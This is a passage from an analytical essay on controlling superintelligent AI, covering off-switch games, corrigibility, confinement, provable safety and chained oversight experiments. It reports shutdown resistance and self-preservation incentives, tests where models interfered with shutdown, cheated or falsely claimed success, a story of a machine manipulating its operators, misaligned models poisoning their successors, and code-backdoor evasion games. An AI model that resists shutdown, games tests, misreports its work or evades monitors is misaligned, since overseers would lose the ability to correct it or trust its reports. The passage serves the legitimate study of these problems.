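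Another argument is about a machine that acts as an ideal adviser. Yudkowsky once proposed that a machine should carry out what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster and had "grown up farther together". Yampolskiy objects that such a machine would serve an imaginary, improved humanity rather than the people alive now. He adds that an adviser with exactly our values wouldn't be much use, while one with different values would take control away from us. The first objection has some force against Yudkowsky's proposal. The second fails because advisers are useful mostly for what they know, so a doctor who wants exactly what her patient wants can still help him.

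Yampolskiy also borrows theorems from other fields, such as Conant and Ashby's proof in cybernetics that the simplest fully successful regulator of a system must be a model of that system. He concludes that people can't regulate a superintelligence because they can't model it. But how much a regulator has to model depends on what it regulates. A fuse can cut off a computer that draws too much current, and it doesn't have to model the computer's calculations to do so. A fuse can't direct a computer, though, so the argument has more force against directing a superintelligence than against stopping it.

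Ashby made another point that seems more troubling. A regulator that works by reacting to errors can never be perfect, because without errors it would have no information to act on. A thermostat turns on the heating only after the room has cooled a little. People also learn to control most technologies through accidents, but that won't work if nobody survives the first serious accident.

The rest of Yampolskiy's case is empirical. He cites past failures of AI systems, the judgement of experts and the likelihood that some people will build harmful machines on purpose. Past failures show that control is difficult, but they don't prove that every future attempt must fail. The experts he quotes disagree widely. One put the chance of successful alignment at about 80 per cent after allowing for other people's doubts, while another gave about 1 per cent for a solution within 20 years. The alignment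 researcher Paul Christiano, also quoted, thinks the lack of a solution so far is little evidence that one is impossible.

Yampolskiy also reproduces two short "proofs" that nobody can keep every advanced AI under control. In one, somebody takes a program that has been proved safe, strips out the safeguards and distributes copies. In the other, a different developer independently builds an unsafe machine. Both predict things that people might well do, but neither is a theorem about machines. The predictions might turn out false if a government could track every computer large enough to run such a program.

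Yampolskiy requires safety with 100 per cent certainty, a standard no technology meets. He accepts that a machine with limited abilities and some autonomy could be very beneficial at limited risk, but insists that partial safety isn't enough when the danger is extinction. Whether he is right depends on how the risk changes over time, which no proof of impossibility establishes. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe every year, humanity would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. If the risk started at 1 in 1,000 and halved every year, the total would never exceed about 1 in 500.

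### Machines with proofs of safety

Some researchers hope instead to use mathematics to make control possible. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that the only way to guarantee control of an AGI is to build it so that it provably meets requirements people set. However intelligent a machine becomes, it can't prove a mathematical falsehood. People could therefore demand a proof that each proposed action is safe, even from a machine whose workings they don't understand.

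This doesn't conflict with the halting problem. The machine would have to find the proof, which might take genius, but a simple program could check it line by line. If the machine couldn't find a proof, nobody would let it act. Melo and colleagues think their work supports this approach, since they also favour building in guarantees from the start over testing a finished machine.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) sets out what such a guarantee needs: a world model that describes how the machine's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines acceptable results, and a verifier that shows the machine meets the specification. The guarantee holds relative to the world model. Ideally, the model would cover every effect that matters for safety and err on the side of caution.

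Suppose a hospital's robot hands out painkillers, and its makers prove that no patient will ever receive more than the maximum adult dose. Although the proof is valid, the robot could still poison a patient who has also been taking a cold remedy containing the same drug, because the world model left out medicines brought from home. It could also poison a small child, because the specification used the adult dose.

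Errors in specifications are already a practical problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic methods for turning ordinary language into formal rules usually produce well-formed rules, but these often don't mean what the original meant, so a proof based on them can give false assurance. In one study it covers, blocking most of an agent's individually unsafe actions didn't reliably lead to the agent finishing its task safely. Only methods that monitor an agent as it runs had a record of use in real products, and their guarantees cover just one or a few steps ahead.

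Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review, that accurate prediction isn't enough to show that a world model is safe, because errors in what it observes, remembers or expects can lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) gives more reason for hope. It cites research in which a machine learned a world model with measurable error, which a proof could allow for. But people can only measure errors in situations they have data on, and a superintelligence would be most valuable for doing things nobody had tried.

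Proofs are more realistic when they cover less. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes a way to prove limits on the actions an agent can take, whatever its aims. The proof covers a simplified model of the software that surrounds the agent, and leaves out the running code's timing, hardware faults and information that leaks through unintended channels. The proof can also hold trivially. For example, if nothing is ever deleted in the model, it is true that every deletion had approval, even if the real agent does delete files.

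Within those limits, proofs could still secure much of the computing infrastructure around AI, for example by guaranteeing which files an agent can read, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). Few organisations used to attempt such proofs because they took so much expert labour, but AI coding agents may now greatly reduce that labour. A developer might then prove that an agent has no way to open a network connection, but proving that it will never persuade an engineer to open one would require a reliable mathematical model of the engineer.

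## Switching the machine off, confining it, or building it to accept correction

Engineers are also the weak point of the simplest safeguard, cutting off the machine's power. In a 1970 passage that lukeprog reproduces, Good answered people who trusted this safeguard with a story about a machine that gets around it. The machine recommends its own operators, advises its owners to pay them well, and picks older men who won't worry about losing their jobs. Then it replaces them with robots. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must keep an eye on the machine's "motivation", just as they should with politicians.

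People take most of these steps for the machine because its advice sounds sensible. A careful employer might choose experienced, well-paid operators anyway. The plan would take years, so the owners could block it early by giving the machine no say in who operates it. That rule would be harder to keep if the machine already advised them on everything else. The same article mentions a proposal for "press-button peace", based on computerized cooperation between countries, so Good was evidently still considering a large role for computers in world affairs.

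### Vinge's prisoner

People could instead limit what the machine can reach from the start. The engineer Eric Drexler expected superhuman machines and thought them dangerous, but he argued that people could confine them with rules or physical barriers, examine their results and use those results safely. Vinge replied in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He thought such a prisoner, given some years of their own time, could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

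At that ratio, an hour's conversation would give the prisoner more than a century to plan what to say. But it might have little information to plan with, because it would wait eleven days for each second of its masters' reply and might know little else about them. People who confine a program can also do things that jailers can't, such as wiping its memory after every conversation, or putting the same question to separate copies and comparing the answers. This would hamper a machine that had to learn its masters' weaknesses by trial and error. It would do less against a machine that could work out a persuasive answer in advance, since identical copies might all arrive at the same one. Confinement can also fail for more ordinary reasons, such as a mistake in setting it up, as developers found in 2026.

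Vinge's argument assumes that the masters follow some of the prisoner's advice. If they ignored all of it, they would have built the machine for nothing. A machine that could answer only one yes-or-no question a day would send out 365 bits a year, about as much as a sentence of eight words. lukeprog's timeline quotes a 1966 version of this dilemma by a writer named Cade. In Cade's version, a country that restricted its machine's data would limit its ability to make good political and economic decisions, while a country that restricted nothing would virtually surrender to the machine's judgement.

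Vinge saw a similar drawback in building rules into the machine's own mind. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would leave it clearly less able than an "unfettered" version, and that competition would then favour the more dangerous machines. He didn't estimate how much ability would be lost, and the loss must vary with the work. Confinement reduces a machine's usefulness least when people can check a result before they act on it, as with a mathematical proof, and most when the machine's job is to act quickly in the world.

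### Why a machine might resist being switched off

In his story, Good assumes that the machine would want to stay on. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reports that some sceptics think a machine has no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programs it to preserve itself. But the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had argued in 2008 that self-preservation would be an instrumental goal for most machines with something to achieve. Stuart Russell, one of Hadfield-Menell's co-authors, gives the example of a robot sent for coffee, which can't fetch it if it is switched off. The robot may have a reason to avoid shutdown even if it is completely indifferent to its own existence.

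Bostrom generalized the idea in 2012, arguing that a wide range of final goals would lead an intelligent machine to keep itself running, keep its present goals, become more intelligent, improve its technology and acquire resources. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. It would explain why a machine with a harmless goal might still be hard to control.

Alex Turner and colleagues proved a related result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose a machine can steer itself into any one of ten permanent states, one of which is being switched off, and each state is randomly given a different score. "Off" has a one-in-ten chance of getting the top score, and in all other cases the machine's best plan is to avoid it. They showed that the same imbalance holds in more complicated worlds, provided that staying on keeps more options open.

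The theorem makes strong assumptions: the world has a finite number of states, the machine can see which one it is in, and it follows the best possible plan for its goal. The result about shutdown also assumes that the machine cares about the distant future nearly as much as the present. A later paper by Turner and a co-author relaxed the requirement of a perfect plan. But the theorem counts possible goals, and developers don't choose goals at random. Training might favour goals that shutdown wouldn't hinder, or it might favour goals that shutdown would prevent the machine from achieving.

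The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) examined Bostrom's list in *Instrumental Divergence* by imagining a rational agent with randomly selected desires and asking which choices it would lean towards. He found that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that give it more choices later. He found no bias towards anything else on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

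Much of this disagreement is about how to count outcomes. In the example with ten states, "off" is a single state. But when people switch off a real machine, the rest of the world can carry on in an enormous number of ways. A machine with random preferences about all of them might often have no reason to resist being switched off. The case for expecting resistance is much stronger when a goal needs continuing work, such as running a factory or curing a disease, and people are likely to give machines goals of this kind.

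A machine whose goals differ from people's won't always fight them. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment research, describes some cases where it might not. The machine might have a limited task and care about nothing beyond it, or the difference in goals might be too small to be worth a conflict. In artificial tests, some current models have interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, though how often they do so depends heavily on the model and its instructions.

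### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for an incentive for a machine to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot can take an action immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to press the switch. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but isn't certain what that is.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6, and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human's judgement is perfect, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot prefers to defer because it wants to avoid a bad action and she can stop it from taking one.

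Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the human always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is nearly sure the action is good.

Now suppose that the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. She allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

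0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This beats acting at once, which is worth 2, only while e is below 0.4. The limit falls as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Robot defers if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10e | 0.4 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 − 10e | 0.05 |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.99 − 10e | 0.001 |

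With equal stakes like these, the robot defers only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. It defers more readily when a bad action would do more harm, because the human's veto then prevents a bigger loss. If a bad action loses 100 instead of 10, a robot that is 95 per cent confident in its action will defer to a human who errs up to about a third of the time.

A fixed error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a human who mostly makes mistakes when little is at stake. They also let the robot's estimate of the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring is then

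Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, and π′ measures how quickly that probability rises as the action gets better, so its average, E[π′], reflects how closely her decisions follow the action's real value. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from her judgement, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. If her decisions had nothing to do with the action's value, the first term would be zero and the robot would have no reason to consult her.

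Deferring isn't always desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler a big red off switch. Designers also can't simply make a robot extremely unsure of what people want, because it would then choose its proposals badly. Even in the researchers' game, which was designed to make the switch attractive, exaggerating the robot's uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and it lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from.

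*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a human with limited rationality. The robot leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences, though uncertainty alone isn't enough. The paper advises against building AI systems on learning methods that ignore uncertainty.

### When a confident machine stops deferring

A robot that is 99.9 per cent sure it is right still gains slightly by consulting a perfect judge, so confidence alone wouldn't make a machine stop deferring, contrary to a common objection. But human supervisors make mistakes. A superintelligence would presumably grow more confident as it learned while their error rate stayed about the same, so it would eventually have no reason to consult them.

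The machine might also resist being switched off while it was still unsure what people wanted, if it expected to learn enough later. Suppose it knows that people want one of two things but can't tell which. A compromise would achieve half of what they want. If people switched the machine off and pursued their real wish without it, they would achieve 60 per cent, so the machine would choose being switched off over compromising. But it could achieve everything they want by staying on and watching them until it knows what that is. Arbital calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

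Defenders of the uncertainty approach correctly reply that this is harmless if the machine would learn what people want by watching them. But safety then depends on the learning method being correct, and people want an off switch in case that method is wrong.

In 1967 Good proved that a rational agent should never turn down free information before making a decision, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem about the game to results of this kind. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that Good's proof requires the agent to maximize expected utility (the average value of the outcome, weighted by probability) and to be certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may decline free information, because evidence is sometimes misleading. The second requirement may not hold either, because a machine that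 understands that it is a physical object has to allow for errors in its own reasoning.

A machine that met all these conditions might still not defer. In Neth's example, a robot assistant called Rob thinks that the value to Alice of an expensive hotel is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5 if her answer is reliable. But her answer could mislead him, because he might mishear her or she might be wrong about what she likes. If the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2 per cent, Rob does better to book without asking. He is 90 per cent sure that Alice would like the hotel, so the equal-stakes rule would have put the limit at 10 per cent. The limit is much lower here because a wrong booking would leave her only 5 worse off on average, while a wrong cancellation would leave her 45 worse off.

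Rob could also ask Alice and then ignore her, because Good's theorem gives him a reason to learn her answer but not to obey it. Neth thinks this undermines the purpose of the game, which was to spare designers from specifying exactly what people want. If Rob's obedience depends on his initial beliefs about Alice, the designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

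A machine might also refuse to defer because it knows more than its operator. Suppose a machine controls the gates of a dam and can read an upstream sensor that the operator can't see. It detects a flood, but the operator sees only dry weather and would refuse to open the gates, so a machine acting in her interest might open them without asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) analyses cases like this, in which each side sees only part of the situation. It proves that a machine has no incentive to defer if it observes everything the human observes. It also warns that simple attempts to make the machine defer may backfire when both sides have partial information.

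This is a serious problem for controlling a superintelligence, which would usually know more than its supervisors. They might still have the advantage of knowing what they themselves wanted, but that advantage would shrink as the machine got better at predicting them.

### A sign error

All these robots are trying to do what people want. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers what happens if a programmer has made a mistake. (In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a machine treats human behaviour as evidence about what it should aim at.) In Carey's example, there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody has reversed a sign in the machine's measure of value. In half of those cases, the faulty machine expects a gain of 54 from an action that actually leaves the human 50 worse off.

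The machine is uncertain about the human's preferences, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend, but it still ignores an instruction to shut down because the action looks good by the faulty measure whatever she prefers. The disaster happens 5 per cent of the time, and the loss averaged over all cases is 2.5. The human can gain at most 2, so she would be better off without the machine.

Carey then supposes that the designers hard-wire the machine to obey the shutdown instruction. The human can now stop a faulty machine before it does any harm, and she gains 0.9 on average by following a cautious plan. So a plain switch is sometimes better than a machine that reasons about whether to obey. But the switch works only in certain situations, and if the faulty machine can avoid them, it will, and the expected loss returns.

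### Corrigibility and indifference

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues tried to specify a corrigible machine, one that would accept correction even if its goals were wrong. In the simplest case, the makers have a shutdown button. The machine should stop when somebody presses the button, and it shouldn't try to prevent or cause the button press. Any machine it builds, and any modified version of itself, must behave the same way.

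An early idea was to pay the machine for being shut down. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim as a machine that switches from one goal to another when somebody presses a button, and wants neither to cause nor to prevent the change. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford suggested giving the machine its normal score, U_X, if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it gets its score for shutting down, U_Y, plus a compensation

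θ = max E[U_X] − max E[U_Y]

which is the difference between the best results it could expect from each goal. For example, if the machine expects 80 from carrying on and 5 from shutting down, θ is 75 and it expects 80 either way. *Utility indifference* credits Armstrong with the first proposal for solving any part of the corrigibility problem, though not with a successful one.

A machine that is indifferent to whether people can press its shutdown button has no reason to preserve the button. In Carey's example, the machine could reuse the button's parts for something else. Even if the benefit is tiny, it takes the parts because it loses nothing by giving up the button. For the same reason, it might build a helper that has no button. Designers could adjust the compensation until the machine was exactly indifferent to these choices too, but its behaviour would then be undefined. If they broke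 every such tie in favour of the human, the machine would wait for instructions whenever shutdown was possible, and there would be little point in letting it act for itself.

Compensation can also reward manipulation if the designers calculate it carelessly. Suppose a machine earns 100 on a fine day and nothing on a stormy one, and half of all days are stormy. When it is shut down, it receives the average of what it earns on days when nobody presses the button. The machine could then get people to press the button on every stormy day. The remaining days would all be fine, so its compensation would rise to 100, and it would average 100 a day instead of 50 without doing any more work.

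A refinement called causal indifference is meant to make a machine prepare for any instructions it might receive without trying to influence them. According to *Human Control* (2023), it gives the machine a reason to stay ready for shutdown and to avoid building helpers that resist it. But the paper concluded that nobody had yet found an algorithm that gives a machine an incentive to accept correction in all the plausible toy examples. Soares and colleagues had called the problem "wide-open" in 2015.

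Designers could also make the machine ignorant of the possibility of shutdown. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), some common learning methods already produce agents that act as if nobody will ever interrupt or change them. Such an agent has no reason to prevent a shutdown, but it also has no reason to preserve the shutdown button. Armstrong showed that this ignorance is in a certain sense equivalent to indifference.

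*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes machines whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would shut such a machine down as a reward for doing a useful task. If it escaped its supervisors' control, it would presumably switch itself off instead of taking over. But it might find a quicker way to get people to switch it off, such as threatening them. The paper argues that designers can overcome this problem, but the machine would still have a motive to look for shortcuts, and some could do a lot of damage before it shut down.

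### Preferences between lives of equal length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved three theorems that help explain why these designs keep failing. An agent that satisfies some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button, even when doing so sets back its other goals. The more an agent cares about the distant future, the more it will sacrifice to influence whether it is still running then.

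Part of the difficulty is that ordinary decision theory requires an agent to rank every pair of outcomes or be exactly indifferent between them. Suppose a machine collects coins and is exactly indifferent between a short life with three coins and a long life with five. Because it prefers a long life with six coins to a long life with five, it must also prefer the long life with six to the short life with three, so a single extra coin gives it a reason to resist shutdown.

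Thornley proposes a machine that has preferences only between lives of the same length. It prefers six coins to five in a long life, and three to two in a short one, but has no preference between any long life and any short one. Adding a coin to one of them doesn't create a preference, as it would if the machine valued them exactly equally. Similarly, someone torn between two careers usually stays torn if one of the salaries goes up slightly. Thornley also requires that the machine not give anything up merely to change the chances of living longer or shorter.

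In 2024 Thornley and colleagues tried this on simple agents that moved around small grids collecting coins. Each grid had a button that delayed the agent's shutdown. The researchers reduced the reward for coins when the agent had often chosen the same shutdown time before. The agents learned to collect coins effectively whichever shutdown time they chose, and to choose between the times more or less at random.

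The proposal improves on indifference by avoiding the fragile balance that indifference depends on. But it doesn't obviously solve the problem of Carey's spare parts. If the machine could get more coins in a life of any given length by dismantling the button, it would have a reason to do so, and would live longer as a side effect. It is also unclear whether training could give a far more capable machine a gap in its preferences that would survive its attempts to improve itself.

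### Putting obedience first

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi gives the machine five separate measures of value, ranked in order. Deference to people comes first, followed by keeping the off switch available to them, telling the truth, having little unnecessary effect on the world, and finally doing the task. Each measure is weighted to outweigh everything below it. For example, if the machine can earn at most 1 point from the task and loses 100 for disobeying an order to stop, no success at the task can make up for disobeying. The task's reward must have an upper limit, or a valuable enough task could outweigh the rest.

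Nayebi proves that such a machine is corrigible in a single round of the off-switch game, even when each side sees only part of the situation. He extends the result to machines that act over many steps and create other machines. Since a trained network would only approximate the five measures, the guarantee over many steps only limits the probability of a violation. It doesn't cover a machine that somebody has tampered with, and the halting problem rules out any general test of whether a tampered machine will ever misbehave.

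This design handles a confident machine, because the machine defers even when it is sure that the human is wrong. But it gives up the protection that made the off-switch game attractive, so a car built this way would stop on the motorway if the toddler pressed the button. The designers would also have to decide whose orders came first. And the proof assumes that the machine has learned the five measures with small errors, which is a large part of what developers don't know how to ensure.

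### What has been tested

Nearly all of this evidence is proofs and very small experiments. The off-switch game has two players and one decision, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues support their theorems with calculated curves. Carey's games have only a few states. *Human Control* reports that the uncertainty approach meets all the criteria of Soares and colleagues in some toy problems. Thornley's grids are more realistic only in that the agents learned their behaviour.

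These results may not transfer to language models. As Neth acknowledges, nothing in the transformer obviously corresponds to maximizing expected utility, so a model might resist shutdown for reasons that none of the theorems describe, or reliably accept it without meeting the conditions of any proof.

Developers mostly train today's models to accept correction as they train other good behaviour, by showing them examples and scoring their responses. They can test whether a model stops when told to. But a model that always stops in tests may have learned to stop only when little is at stake. People can't safely check whether a superintelligence has this flaw by letting it do something dangerous and then telling it to stop.

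## Asking the machine how to control it

A superintelligence that people can't safely test might still be able to tell them how to control it. Good's condition amounts to this strategy. Like his intelligence explosion, the strategy relies on the machine surpassing people at every intellectual activity, which would include working out how to control machines.

In 1982 Good extended the idea to ethics. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, he said that the problems of philosophy were nowhere near solved after 2,500 years, and that building the ultraintelligent machine first and asking it to solve them "cannot be ruled out". In 1959 he had wanted people to give machines the aim of serving humanity, but under the 1982 plan, people would have to live with the machine for a while before they knew what its aims should be.

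Both ideas are circular. People should act on the machine's advice about control only if they have good reason to trust the machine. The best reason would be that it has good aims or is already under control, which is what the advice was supposed to achieve.

Asking an ultraintelligent machine how to control it is like a bank asking a suspected burglar which lock to buy. He may know weaknesses in locks that the bank's staff would never find, but he may also recommend one he can open. The bank could still use his advice if someone else could test the lock thoroughly, or if a less skilled locksmith it had trusted for years could review the recommendation. Researchers hope to handle a machine's advice in the same two ways. They could ask for answers that are easier to verify than to find, or use weaker, trusted systems to help oversee slightly stronger ones.

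### Checking the answer

Checking the machine's answer works best when the answer is a mathematical proof written in a formal language, because a simple program can verify it whatever the machine's motives. Proofs in ordinary mathematical prose are riskier, since AI models have already produced convincing but false ones.

Software is harder to check. Suppose the machine supplies a program that takes a 64-bit number and works correctly on every input except one, which unlocks something it shouldn't. Testing every input at a million a second would take about 585,000 years. A reviewer might find the fault by reading the program, or demand a proof that it meets its specification, but both get harder as programs grow. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People couldn't reliably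 judge whether the code was safe to run, or whether the model was answering questions about it honestly.

Now suppose the machine reports that it has designed a successor with good aims. No program can check this claim line by line, because nobody knows how to write "good aims" as a specification. People also can't test the successor by giving it the chance to do serious damage. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and measurements of activity inside its network, and judge how much this evidence reveals about how the successor would behave with real power.

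In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) argue that this judgement could go badly wrong even if no machine is trying to deceive anyone. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those that people systematically misjudge, and Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research is full of them.

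One such task is combining evidence, because each test could be sound on its own terms and the overall conclusion still far too confident. Suppose five tests each miss a successor with bad aims one time in ten. If the misses are independent, a bad successor passes all five once in 100,000 times. But perhaps all five tests assume that the successor can't tell a test from real use. If there is a 5 per cent chance that this assumption is false, and a bad successor would then pass everything, its chance of passing all five is about one in 20.

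Human researchers make this mistake too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect machines' mistakes to be harder to spot. If training rewards research that human judges approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones those judges miss. Some errors will also look unlike human ones. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A thousand copies of one model are also likely to share their blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand people.

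Many errors in AI research are still fairly easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of samples. The testers knew the right answer in advance, but they wouldn't know it for a claim about a successor's aims. Science usually recovers from mistakes of judgement because later experiments expose them, as they did the nineteenth-century belief that an ether carried light. In alignment, a mistake could be exposed by the release of a dangerous machine.

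The answer to Good's question about ethics may be even harder to check. If a machine concluded that people should give up a cherished practice or hand more decisions to machines, critics might be unable to find a faulty step, and they wouldn't know whether the conclusion was wisdom, an honest mistake or manipulation. The machine could still help moral philosophers by pointing out contradictions and consequences that people could confirm for themselves, but Good hoped it would finish the philosophers' work.

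### Twenty generations

The other way out of the circle is to proceed in small steps. People begin with a system weak enough for them to check and use it to help study and train a slightly stronger one, which then helps with the next. Bowkis and colleagues describe people gradually delegating more of the work, in the hope that each system is capable enough to handle the small gap between itself and its successor.

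Using each system to help control its successor requires the first system to be trustworthy and every handover to succeed. If each generation preserves the intended aims with probability 0.99, the probability that they survive twenty generations is 0.99^20, or about 0.82. If each generation preserves them with probability 0.95, it falls to about 0.36.

| Chance of keeping the aims at each handover | Chance after 20 generations | The same if people catch and fix four failures in five | Generations until the chance falls to half |
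|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 69 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 13.5 |

Multiplying like this assumes that the risk is the same at every handover, whatever happened at the others, which may not hold. Suppose every generation uses the same training method, which has a 99 per cent chance of always working and otherwise never works. The chance that the aims last twenty generations is then also 99 per cent, because the only uncertainty is whether the method works. But the risk may grow as the machines become harder to understand. If it is 1 per cent at the first handover, 2 per cent at the second and so on up to 20 per cent, the chance of getting through all twenty is about 10 per cent.

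Correcting faults between generations helps a great deal. If people catch and fix four failures in five before each new machine takes over, a 5 per cent risk per generation falls to 1 per cent, and the chance that the machine still has the wanted aims after twenty generations rises from 0.36 to 0.82. People might also repair inherited faults. If they fix half of these in each generation, and the risk of a new fault stays at 5 per cent, the chance that the latest machine has the wanted aims levels off at about 0.91.

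If each handover carries a 5 per cent risk of giving the next machine the wrong aims, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of the twenty machines starts out with them, and it could do lasting harm before anyone repaired it. Repair also depends on corrigibility, since a machine with the wrong aims might hide the fault or resist correction. If the first machine's aims were wrong, even perfect copying would pass the mistake on to its successors.

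Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, suggest measuring how long control is likely to last by its half-life,

t½ = τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − p)

where p is the probability of permanently losing control on each occasion and τ is the time between occasions. If each handover is one occasion and generations last three months, a 1 per cent risk gives a half-life of about 17 years, and a 5 per cent risk gives a little over three. With a new generation every month, these fall to under six years and about 13 months. Smaller steps don't automatically help either, because there are more of them. Replacing 20 handovers with 40 makes the series safer only if it more than halves the risk of each.

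### The machine has the same problem

A machine that designs a more intelligent successor faces much the same problem as its own makers. The successor may outthink it, the training process doesn't let it write in the successor's aims directly, and it can't safely test the successor by giving it real power. Bowkis and colleagues add that if the successor will also do alignment research, somebody has to establish that people can rely on that research when they assess the next machine.

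The machine would have some advantages over people. It could work faster, run many experiments at once and perhaps read a neural network's internal activity better than any human can. The successor might also closely resemble the machine, which would make mistakes easier to anticipate. But these advantages have to keep up with the successor's growing complexity, which is not guaranteed.

If the machine has the aims people want, it has as much reason as they do to be careful about its successor. If its aims are different, it has a reason to give the successor those aims instead. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors in this way. The systems' research might look excellent, because a method for passing on aims can work equally well whatever the aims are.

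### Weak teachers and strong pupils

Burns and colleagues, who were then at OpenAI, devised the standard experiment on weak oversight in 2023. They first trained a small language model on correct answers to a task. This model then answered a new set of questions, making some mistakes, and a much stronger model learned from its answers. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. They scored the result by the performance gap recovered:

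PGR = (pupil − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60 per cent right, the pupil gets 75 and the ceiling is 90, the PGR is 0.5. A pupil that only copied its teacher, mistakes included, would score 0.

The pupils consistently did better than their teachers. With a teacher at the level of the 2019 model GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80 per cent when the researchers encouraged it to give confident answers. This is probably because a strong model already has much of the ability it needs, and the teacher only has to draw it out. Results were poor on predicting which of a chatbot's replies people would prefer, the task closest to actual alignment training.

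Burns and colleagues list two ways in which their experiment may have been too easy. The models had learned from text by people who could do the tasks well, but a superhuman model will have no examples of superhuman work to learn from. It may also find it easier to imitate its supervisors' errors, because it will know a great deal about how people think. Another limitation is that GPT-4 had no apparent reason to mislead its supervisor. The experiment tested whether a supervisor that knows less than a model can still train it, but not what happens when the model has aims of its own.

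Engels and colleagues tested opposition directly by having language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini". In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to identify a secret killer. In Debate, a judge hears two models argue for opposite answers. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another looks for it. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a third model narrates.

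Engels and colleagues rated the models on the same kind of scale as chess players, fitted curves to the results, and calculated how a chain of Guards would fare against a Houdini 400 points stronger than the first Guard. Even with the best number of steps, oversight succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time in Debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent in Wargames. A judge in Debate would be right half the time by tossing a coin. Success rates were lower against stronger opponents.

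In the calculations, small steps helped when the Guard had the advantage at equal ability, in some cases raising the chance of success from about 5 per cent to 95 per cent. When the Houdini had the advantage, a single step was best, because every extra step was another chance to lose. This suggests that people should first look for forms of oversight that give the overseer the advantage, and then decide how many steps to take.

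The success rates aren't predictions about real machines. The models were acting parts assigned by the researchers, and describing an escape to a narrator is very different from escaping. Nobody tested a whole chain of overseers, and the models date from early 2025 or before. But some details are encouraging. In three games, general ability improved the Guards' play more than the Houdinis'. Backdoor Code was the exception, but even there the stronger Houdinis did better because their flawed programs worked more often, not because they hid the flaws better.

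### Machines that do alignment research

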